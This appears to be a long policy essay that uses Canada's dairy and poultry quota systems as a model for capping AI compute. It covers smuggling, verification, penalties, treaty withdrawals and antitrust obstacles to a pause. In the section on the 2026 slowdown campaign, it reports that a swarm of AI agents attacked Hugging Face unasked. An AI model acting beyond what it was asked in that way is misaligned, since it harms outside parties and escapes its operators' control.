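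Goods can also move between neighbours. Germany could buy chips freely while Poland had an allocation, even though both belong to the European Union's single market, where goods cross borders without customs checks. Canada's early egg boards had the same problem with eggs from neighbouring provinces.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule, so nobody knows how well national allocations would have worked. They were never meant to be a world cap, because they set no limit for the United States or its closest partners. A world cap could reuse the accounting method but would have to include those countries.

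### Evidence of chip smuggling

Smuggling chips is more profitable than smuggling cheese. Suppose a server with eight H100s weighs 130 kilograms, costs $280,000, and sells for 50% more in a country that can't buy it legally. The smuggler makes $140,000, or over $1,000 a kilogram, compared with about $5 for cheddar.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it.

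If the central estimate is right, the smuggled chips could do about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at the chip speed assumed earlier, enough for 46 training runs of Llama 3.1 405B. But the chips went to many buyers, who could not easily have combined them for one large run.

Chip smugglers use methods similar to those of food importers. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a scheme to send at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and other restricted places, in which workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a made-up company. Chips are easier to track than chicken because they have serial numbers. A regulator could record every chip at the factory and later ask its owner to show the chip.

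Smuggling can defeat a national ban on AI chips even when it is small compared with legal trade. Canada's milk price hardly changes if 1% of the country's cheese is contraband, but 1% of the world's AI chips could support a serious developer. However, smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so even imperfect controls slow buyers down.

### Using chips without importing them

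A Chinese developer that can't import the best chips can rent them in another country. It sends its code and data over the internet to a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, which does the computing and returns the finished model as a file. By contrast, a Canadian cheesemaker that uses milk produced in Wisconsin has to bring it through customs.

On November 19, 2026, the United States extended its controls to remote access. Companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government can enforce the rule because data centres abroad still depend on American-designed chips, and an operator that breaks it might not get any more.

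The rule seems to affect something developers need. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Business Times report, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

An operator still has to find out who its customers are. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere, or split its work among several data centres so that none supplies a "significant" amount. Banks have a similar problem with money laundering, which they address partly by checking who really owns an account.

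Most plans for an AI treaty barely address rented chips. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two require computing providers to verify their customers' identities, and only MIRI's draft treaty restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

Canada's system has to limit imports, but a country that capped its own developers' compute would have to watch for research moving abroad. If the United States limited how much research compute each company could use at home, companies could rent more overseas. A regulator could prevent most of this by counting all the compute a company uses, wherever the chips are. Canada can't impose production quotas on farmers in Wisconsin, but the United States can regulate what American companies do overseas. Companies might then move their research to a foreign firm that was independent only on paper.

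### Cloud services and downloaded models

A customer in Toronto who uses a chatbot hosted in another country is importing a service. Only data crosses the border, mixed in with the country's other internet traffic. If a national cap made domestic AI scarce and expensive, many customers could switch to a foreign service in minutes.

A government could still restrict such a service by forbidding domestic companies to buy it, ordering internet providers to block the website, and stopping banks from sending the payments. Large businesses would mostly obey because they have a lot to lose. Some individuals would get around the block, but they use much less computing than large companies.

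The government could copy the tariff-rate quota by letting foreign developers sell a set number of tokens a year and taxing sales beyond that. It would have to rely on the developers' own reports or on domestic customers' bills, since it could not inspect the imports.

Open-weight models are harder to restrict. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Downloading them takes about an hour and a half at one gigabit per second, and the file fits on a portable drive. Once someone has brought a copy into the country, others can get it domestically. A foreign developer could also train a model on a capped developer's answers, a method called distillation, and that model could enter the country the same way.

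The government could regulate what people run instead of what they download. A company that wants to serve millions of customers with a foreign model needs a data centre, which it can't easily hide. The regulator could bar domestic data centres from running models above a certain capability, or count the computing those models use against the cap. Neither rule would stop someone from running one copy on a few chips in an office.

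### What trade rules allow

Trade agreements have so far tried to keep governments from taxing data at the border. In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed the promise about every two years. In 2024, they agreed that it would expire at their next ministerial conference or on March 31, 2026, whichever came first. The North American trade agreement also bans such duties, and its ban does not depend on the WTO's.

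That ban would hinder a dairy-style tariff on foreign AI among Canada, the United States and Mexico. But it concerns duties, and a regulator worried about dangerous AI would more likely forbid a model than tax it.

A ban could break other trade rules. The North American agreement generally forbids members from treating each other's digital products worse than similar domestic ones, but it lets each country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. A rule that applied the same capability limit to domestic and foreign models would be much easier to defend than one that only kept out foreign models. The old GATT exception for farm products rested on much the same idea.

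Governments can also control the export of models. The January 2025 rule would have required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, although it exempted models whose weights anyone could download. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

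Anthropic could comply by switching off access, because the models ran on computers it controlled or rented. Moonshot could not do the same for a model whose weights it had already published. A government therefore has a reason to act before a developer releases the weights, although that is also when the government knows least about how people will use the model.

### A national cap and a global cap

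Canada's dairy farmers can ignore how much milk Wisconsin produces as long as most of it stays there. But a country that capped AI research on its own would have to worry about research abroad, because a dangerous foreign model could harm its people even if none of them used it. Keeping out foreign AI services would protect domestic developers' sales but barely slow their foreign competitors.

Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of their foreign rivals and a cap halves the Americans' pace. If the rivals keep their pace, they gain six months a year and catch up after two years. If export controls on chips slow the rivals to three-quarters of their old pace, they gain only three months a year and catch up after four years. A country with a national cap would therefore need strict controls on what its rivals can buy or rent. Those controls work best for the United States and the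 few other countries that make essential parts of the chips. A country like Canada would have little to withhold.

Unlike Canada's dairy tariffs, the controls also give rivals a reason to build their own supply chain. China would have to replace several suppliers that took decades to develop their technology, but every year of restrictions makes that investment more attractive.

A cap that covered every country would need no tariffs, because there would be no foreign supply to keep out. The main risk would be chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could keep track of new chips today, because so few factories can make them. As a last resort, governments could halt production at those factories.

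Chips that already exist are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners held another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only about 15% of the total, though its search was limited to large sites and public information.

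If 1% of all chips stayed hidden, they could do about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year under the assumptions used earlier. That would be enough for two runs at the loosest treaty limit of 10^27, or about 2,500 at MIRI's limit of 10^24. The hidden stock would not grow if inspectors tracked every new chip. But hidden chips can work for years without the regular new shipments that cheese smuggling requires, so inspectors would have to find most of the existing chips when the agreement began.

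## Checking compliance and punishing overproduction

A Canadian dairy farmer who wanted to sell milk outside the quota system would have to sell it quickly, because raw milk spoils within days even when refrigerated and most farm tanks fill up in about the same time. The farmer would also have few buyers. Farmers must sell through their provincial board, federal rules ban sales of raw milk to the public, and three companies (Saputo, Agropur and Lactalis) process most of the country's milk. A processor that bought milk secretly would be cheating the board that supplies the rest of its milk.

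Most of the board's evidence on compliance comes from the truck and laboratory measurements it already needs to pay farmers. The processor measures the milk again on arrival, so the board can compare the two totals.

Boards have more trouble checking how processors use the milk. Processors pay more for milk they sell for drinking than for milk they dry into powder, so a processor could save money by misreporting the use. To catch this, auditors compare a processor's purchases with the products it makes and sells. Someone auditing AI compute would have a similar job if they had to separate research from customer service, but they would have no physical products to count.

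Quotas are harder to enforce when the product can be stored for a long time. Quebec has its own quotas, outside the national system, for maple syrup, which lasts for years in a barrel. Some producers have sold syrup without telling their provincial federation, which has responded by seizing barrels and posting guards at farms. An AI model can be stored even longer than syrup and is much easier to move.

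### A farm that is 5% over

The "production discipline" that Dairy Farmers of Ontario describes in *Managing Supply* works mainly through the milk cheque. Under Ontario's long-standing rules, a farm can run up to ten days' production ahead of its quota and up to 30 days behind. Milk beyond the ten days earns nothing, and the board still charges the farmer for trucking and fees. A farm that falls more than 30 days behind loses the right to make up the difference.

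Suppose a farm has quota for 100 kilograms of butterfat a day and ships 105. Each extra kilogram brings in $20 and costs $10 in feed and other expenses, plus $1 for trucking and fees. The ten-day allowance is 1,000 kilograms, so the farm uses it up in 200 days and makes an extra $9,000. After that, it loses $55 a day on milk it isn't paid for. By the end of the first year the gain is gone, and each further year at that level costs the farm about $20,000.

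Alberta farmers will pay around $17 a kilogram for a credit because it lets them earn about $20 on a kilogram that would otherwise earn nothing.

An AI regulator would need to be stricter about saving unused quota. Under grandfathering, Atlas, the hypothetical market leader, had 60 units of research compute a year, and a frontier training run took 70. If Atlas could carry 10 unused units into the next year, it could complete the run without buying a permit. Ontario's 30-day limit would let it carry over only 4.9 units.

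### The European levy

Under the European Union's former milk quotas, the levy a farmer owed for overproducing depended on how much other farmers produced. Each country had a national quota, and a country that exceeded it owed the EU a levy on the excess, which in later years was €27.83 per 100 kilograms. The country was supposed to collect the money from the farmers responsible, but it could first apply some farmers' unused quota to other farmers' excess.

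A farmer with quota for a million kilograms of milk might have shipped 50,000 more and sold the extra for 35 cents a kilogram, or €17,500. If the country as a whole stayed under its quota, the farmer owed nothing. If the country went over and other farmers' unused quota covered 60% of this farmer's excess, the levy was €5,566. If there was no unused quota to share, the levy was €13,915, which left the farmer about 7 cents a kilogram, probably too little to pay for the feed.

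Many farmers took the gamble and overproduced. In 2014–15, the last year of EU milk quotas, twelve countries exceeded their quotas and owed €818 million, which works out to about 2.9 million tonnes of milk. Italy's treasury had paid the EU for years of earlier overproduction without recovering much of the money from farmers, and farmers who expected it to pay had little reason to cut production. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy had broken its obligations, and about €1.3 billion was still outstanding.

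Sharing unused quota would also be risky with only a few AI developers. If Birch used little of its quota one year, Atlas could go far over its own limit and pay no penalty. Total compute would stay within the cap, but Atlas might have used the extra compute for a much larger model than the regulator expected.

### How large a penalty has to be

Ontario gets by with a mild penalty because it catches practically every overrun. If a permit costs *P*, a regulator detects unpermitted use with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F*, then a developer who cares only about money will buy the permit when

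*qF* > *P*

If a permit costs $7 million and the regulator catches every violation, any penalty above $7 million per unit is enough to deter overproduction. If the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to exceed $28 million per unit.

Small overruns could be very hard to prove. The strong auditing that Larsen and Dean describe might still be off by about 6%, so an auditor couldn't be sure that a developer who was 5% over had broken the rules. The harm would be modest, because under the square-root rule in Gan's models, 5% more research compute speeds up research by about 2.5%. A regulator could set the cap a little lower to allow for this, and deduct any overrun it can prove from the developer's next quota, perhaps taking three units for every unit over the cap.

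### Where inspectors could count computing

No single organization handles all AI computing the way a milk board handles a province's milk, but several see part of it. Chip designers know whom they sell to, and chip manufacturers know how many chips they make. Cloud providers record their customers' chip-hours for billing, and power companies meter the electricity. Training Llama 3.1 405B probably took about 43 gigawatt-hours, including cooling. A power company could hardly overlook that much electricity, but its meter wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

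Inspectors would need to track new chips, find existing ones, and check what people do with all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the methods in eight proposals by which of these jobs they help with. They think tracking new chips and checking how chips are used are feasible with methods as blunt as halting chip production or switching off a data centre. They expect finding existing chips to fail first as the limits get stricter and smaller sites begin to matter.

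| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where each new chip goes | Feasible now, if the few manufacturers cooperate |
| Sales and ownership records | Who owns most existing chips | In use |
| Satellite images | The location of large data centres | In use |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load, though not its purpose | Partly in use; needs power companies' help |
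| On-site inspectors and cameras | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Feasible now, if inspectors have access |
| Power and network sensors | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Laboratory tests |
| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether a developer ran the code it declared | Still in development |

Satellites are good at detecting data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The evidence is one open-source classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Even so, inspectors would have far fewer places to visit than Canada's milk trucks, which stop at 9,430 farms about every two days.

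Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest limit in the treaties. They would reach *Building the Pause Button*'s limit of 10^25 in about a month and MIRI's 10^24 in three days. MIRI's draft therefore calls for monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, far below what satellites can pick out. Inspectors would have to rely on records, interviews and whistleblowers instead.

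Governments are starting to collect some of the records. In November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed a yearly survey of power use at data centres of 1 megawatt or more. It would cover about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would help inspectors list sites but would be too infrequent to catch a training run in progress. Llama's chip-hours would take 16,384 chips about 78 days, so a run that began just after one survey could end months before the next.

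Nvidia is also preparing location checks for cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date and that the checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. The 100,000 chips in the headline are about 0.5% of the world's total.

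### Telling training from other work

A sensor on a chip's power supply may be the closest equivalent to a milk meter. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into an AI chip while it was idle, training a model and running a finished one. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the current recorded during permitted work, which was idling and running finished models. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training.

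False alarms could still be a nuisance. When Kimpson used the method for continuous monitoring, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could probably ignore alarms from single chips and look for groups of alarms. A rate based on one alarm is unreliable, but the method still needs a test in a working data centre.

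A sensor like this suits a ban on training better than it suits a quota. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes between checking that chips only run permitted models and checking that training stays below a set number of FLOP. A quota requires the second kind of check, which is probably harder. A cap on research requires even more checking, because AI agents do research by running finished models, and on a power sensor their work could look much like customer service. Lifland's verified compute allocation disclosures are meant to fill this gap by having auditors check what each job was for.

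David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the sensors and software aren't ready. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. The tools also look affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

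### Plan A's estimate of unlocated chips

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. The figure appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. The reasoning is that most chips are in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and that inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

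The 98.5% figure is a forecast of what two cooperating governments could do. Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's chips to their owners. The governments should do better because they could demand records that Epoch AI couldn't see, but nobody has shown that they would reach 98.5%. Smuggled chips are a particular worry. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the Chinese government knew where these chips were, it could declare them when it joined the agreement.

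If 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, inspectors would miss about 303,000. In a year, those chips could together perform 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If China hid 1.5% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners, it would have about 17,000 hidden chips, enough for five or six such training runs a year. Koopmanschap and Barten, who don't use the 98.5% figure, conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

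The AI Futures Project worries more about a hidden project that automates AI research and overtakes everyone else than about a hidden Llama. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that this would take more than a decade with 1.5% of the compute. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of topics for further research, allows a rough check. It estimates that such an acceleration would be about six times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

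Suppose the leading company has a fifth of the world's chips and would need 1.5 years at full speed, the figure in the AI Futures Project's earlier example. A hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would have about a thirteenth of the company's compute. At Larsen's rate, it would be about 7.5 times slower and need 11 years. The ends of the range give 6 and 16 years.

So "more than a decade" is a reasonable central guess, though 6 years would leave much less room. The calculation also assumes that the hidden project has to make its own progress. But Plan A would publish all AI research, which would help hidden projects too, and Larsen lists the theft of model weights as an unsolved problem. Larsen says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

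Inspectors are also more likely to find the project the longer it runs. If they had a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would have about a 31% chance of lasting 11 years undetected. At 20% a year, that chance would fall to about 9%. Whistleblower protections, which five of the eight proposals include, could help a good deal, because many people would have to keep quiet for a project to stay secret for a decade.

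### Why a fine comes too late

When a dairy farm ships too much milk, the board can refuse to pay for it and let the farm make up the difference later. A developer who finishes an illegal training run still has the model after being fined. The fine might not deter a developer who expects the model to be worth more than the whole company, and if the model is dangerous enough, no one may survive to pay the fine.

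A regulator could order the developer to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Deletion orders are useful, but the regulator can't easily prove that no copy survives. The developer's staff would also remember how they built the model, so the next run could take less compute.

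Dairy boards accept surplus milk and settle the account afterwards, but they try to stop contaminated milk before it reaches anyone, which makes contamination the closer parallel to excess AI compute. A truck mixes milk from several farms, so antibiotics in one farm's milk can spoil the whole load. The driver can refuse milk that smells wrong or is too warm, and the plant tests each truckload for antibiotics before unloading it. Boards can also stop collecting from a farm that keeps failing its quality tests.

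An AI regulator could make the same distinction. It could deduct a small overrun of research compute from later allowances, as Ontario does with surplus milk. A run above the per-run limit would need approval before it started.

### Sanctions that act beforehand

Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison require approval before a training run. A licence lets the regulator examine a developer's plans and refuse the run, or withdraw the licence after it starts. The main drawbacks are delay and the power it gives officials to favour one company over another. Officials would also see trade secrets, so rivals would have a reason to hire them later.

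Cutting off a developer's supply of new chips works slowly. If everyone else's stock quadruples in a year, a developer that gets no deliveries ends the year with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had, but it can still use the ones it owns. A regulator that discovers a dangerous run in progress needs to stop it within days, and the surest way is to cut the power to the site.

A shutdown is expensive if the regulator is wrong. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, closing a site with 10,000 of them costs $480,000 a day in lost rent. Customers could lose much more, especially if a hospital or bank depends on the service. Inspectors could reduce the damage by stopping only the chips involved in the suspect run, if they can identify them.

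According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would eventually put software in the chips that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and anyone reselling chips would need permission. Developers would enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database.

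In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander argues that these rules are ordinary, though chips are an unusual product to apply them to. He recalls a story about a Washington insider who was tired of technology people warning that some regulation would require a world dictatorship, when the government had regulated "eggs or milk or something" that way for fifty years. He mainly compares chips to addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose factories and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections. Those rules add little to the medicines' price, but they cause paperwork and occasional severe shortages. He guesses that Plan A would put chips among the most heavily regulated 5% or so of American industries and raise their price by a few percent.

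The comparison is fair for factories and data centres, which are few and belong to large companies, so most people would never meet an inspector. It is less reassuring about the power to halt chips. A milk board that stops collecting from one farm hurts one family, while a government that can halt every large data centre can silence a company it dislikes or interrupt services that millions of people use. If two governments hold this power and either can act alone, someone is more likely to stop a dangerous run, but someone is also more likely to misuse the power. Requiring both to agree would make both outcomes less likely.

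How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on the method. A power sensor reveals little about what customers ask a chatbot, whereas an auditor checking that their requests aren't disguised research may have to read some of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calls for consumer AI services to keep no customer data, which would protect customers but leave auditors with less evidence. MIRI's draft treaty is more intrusive because it would monitor where AI researchers work. A strict compute limit may require such monitoring, because sites too small for satellites to find still need skilled staff.

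Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models after 2030. Astral Codex Ten says nobody would search personal computers for old models, but still considers the ban a real loss of freedom. The rules might later extend to ordinary computers. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, more than anyone could secretly assemble today. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to cap the number of ordinary chips or require designs that can't train AI.

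The harshest sanction would apply to countries. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo wants any data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if the agreement breaks down, so that nobody can race ahead with the extra chips. This would address Forethought's worry about stockpiled compute. It would also destroy computers that hospitals, companies and governments relied on, so a country might hesitate to carry it out even after the other side had cheated.

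## Keeping provinces and countries in the agreement

Canada's farm quotas depend on agreements that governments can leave. British Columbia left the national chicken plan in 1989 and stayed out for more than a decade, and Alberta left at the start of 2014. Both thought their share of the national total was too small. The plan survived both exits, even though the other provinces could not threaten anything as drastic as destroying data centres.

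### How ten provinces share one system

An egg board needs both the federal power over trade between provinces and the provincial power over trade within them, because nobody knows whether a newly laid egg will be eaten in its own province or another.

During the Chicken and Egg War, Manitoba's government drafted rules on eggs from other provinces that resembled Quebec's, then asked the courts whether the rules were legal. In 1971 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a province could not impose them because they interfered with trade between provinces.

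For each poultry product, federal and provincial ministers and the marketing boards sign an agreement under the 1972 Farm Products Marketing Agencies Act. Dairy has a similar national plan. The two levels of government combine their powers. For example, Ottawa lets provincial boards regulate eggs that leave the province, and the boards set farm quotas that add up to the national agency's figure, including quotas for eggs that stay in the province.

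The Supreme Court upheld most of the egg plan in 1978. In 2005 it ruled against a Quebec farmer who had raised far more chicken than his quota allowed and sold it in Ontario. He argued that a provincial board could not limit chicken meant for another province, but the court accepted the limit as part of a joint federal-provincial scheme.

Some provinces cooperate more closely than the national plans require. Heminthavong writes that the five eastern provinces that pool their milk revenue adopted a joint policy on quota prices in 2008. Two years later, Quebec and Ontario capped the price at $25,000 a unit. A few countries could likewise adopt stricter AI limits among themselves without waiting for the other members of a larger agreement.

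### Why Alberta left and came back

Alberta's population was growing faster than Canada's, but the national agency allocated new chicken quota mostly in proportion to existing shares. Suppose a province's demand for chicken grows by 4% a year while its quota grows by 2%. After ten years, demand is 48% higher and quota only 22% higher, so farmers elsewhere supply the difference.

Later in 2014 the provinces agreed on a new formula that accounted for factors such as population growth, and Alberta rejoined. Leaving had worked as a bargaining tactic. It was also fairly safe, because federal tariffs still protected Alberta's market and its farmers kept the protected price.

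Alberta had good reasons not to ship large amounts of chicken to other provinces while it was outside the agreement. This would have lowered the price for its own farmers, and Ottawa could have used its power over trade between provinces to stop the shipments. The farmers also had valuable quota to protect. Heminthavong puts the value of all farm quota in Alberta at $4.06 billion in 2017, up from $1.1 billion in 1998.

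Farmers in the Northwest Territories had less bargaining power. The territory had no share of the national egg quota because it had produced almost no eggs in the years used to set the shares. When farmers there later sold eggs elsewhere in Canada, the egg agency took them to court. The farmers argued that the plan violated their constitutional rights, including the right to earn a living anywhere in the country, but the Supreme Court upheld the plan in 1998. A country with no AI industry when a treaty set its shares could have the same problem.

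### What a province gains by staying

A made-up example shows why the border matters so much. Two provinces have the same number of egg buyers. A crate of eggs costs $20 to produce, and its price is $140 minus $10 for every thousand crates the two provinces together sell each week. Under their agreement, each province produces 3,000 crates a week, the price is $80, and the farmers in each province make a weekly profit of $180,000. A province that leaves the agreement produces 4,000 crates a week.

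| One province's choice | Open border, neighbour keeps to its quota | Open border, neighbour expands | No sales across the border without quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to its quota | $180,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 |
| Leave and expand | $200,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |

With an open border, a province earns more by leaving the agreement, whatever its neighbour does. But if both leave, each earns $160,000 instead of the $180,000 it would earn if both stayed. The early cooperatives in the Okanagan and on the Prairies failed in roughly this way.

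If provinces can keep out eggs produced without quota, a province that leaves the agreement has to sell all 4,000 crates at home. The price there falls to $60, leaving its farmers $20,000 a week worse off than if it had stayed. The neighbour still makes $180,000. Federal law and the courts gave Canada something close to this arrangement, so a province could benefit from the agreement without having to trust the others.

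### How farmers may agree to produce less

Canadian farmers limit their output together, which competition law usually forbids. Competitors in Canada who agree to restrict output can go to prison for up to 14 years. But the act that created the poultry and egg agencies exempts their authorized arrangements with producers from the Competition Act, and courts have long held that people don't break competition law by doing what another valid law requires. Egg farmers who agreed privately to cut output would not be protected.

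American courts also treat production limits imposed by a state differently from limits that producers agree among themselves. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to raise their price. Growers had asked for the programme and voted for it, but the state imposed it, so the court did not treat it as a private conspiracy. In a 2011 case about potato growers who had agreed to plant less, a federal judge in Idaho said that the antitrust exemption for farm cooperatives didn't cover limits on planting.

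AI developers have no equivalent legal protection. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause in AI development could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust (competition) law. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and they could treat a pause as one. Companies might argue that the pause was for safety, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who said that competing on price would endanger the public.

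Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause effective would help prove an illegal agreement between the companies. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but none can count on the others to stop. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend. A formal pact with notifications, checks and penalties would be the most reliable version but the hardest to defend in court.

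Felstead thinks a law ordering developers to stop at a set capability would remove most of this problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would do roughly the same for AI companies as the 1972 act did for egg farmers.

### The 2026 campaign to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from AI company employees, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. By the time 1,171 people had signed it, its supporters included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

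Amodei published a plan in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that two things had convinced him to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
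2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that, for the second step, Amodei asked Washington to mediate or to grant a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company didn't intend to wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

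On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk. If the plaintiffs win, they could collect three times their losses.

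Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the AI companies' sincerity. The Trump administration later dismissed their request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

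Critics outside the government were suspicious too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf's point is fair even if Amodei is sincere, because a slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead.

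Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, disputes the need for a waiver, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That may well be true of sharing test results. But a joint cap on research compute would be much closer to an egg quota, and a cautious company would want a statute permitting it before signing.

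On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The November essay and the reply

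In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous models. It would also delay the use of each significantly better model in AI research for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a short version of the deployment lag discussed earlier.

Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. Even if dangerous AI is six model generations away, which Häggström considers optimistic, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

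The AI Futures Project's estimates for these measures are also modest. Lifland projects that a 60–90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed a large training run. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

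Lifland supports the wait but would prefer a pause and talks with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country may develop.

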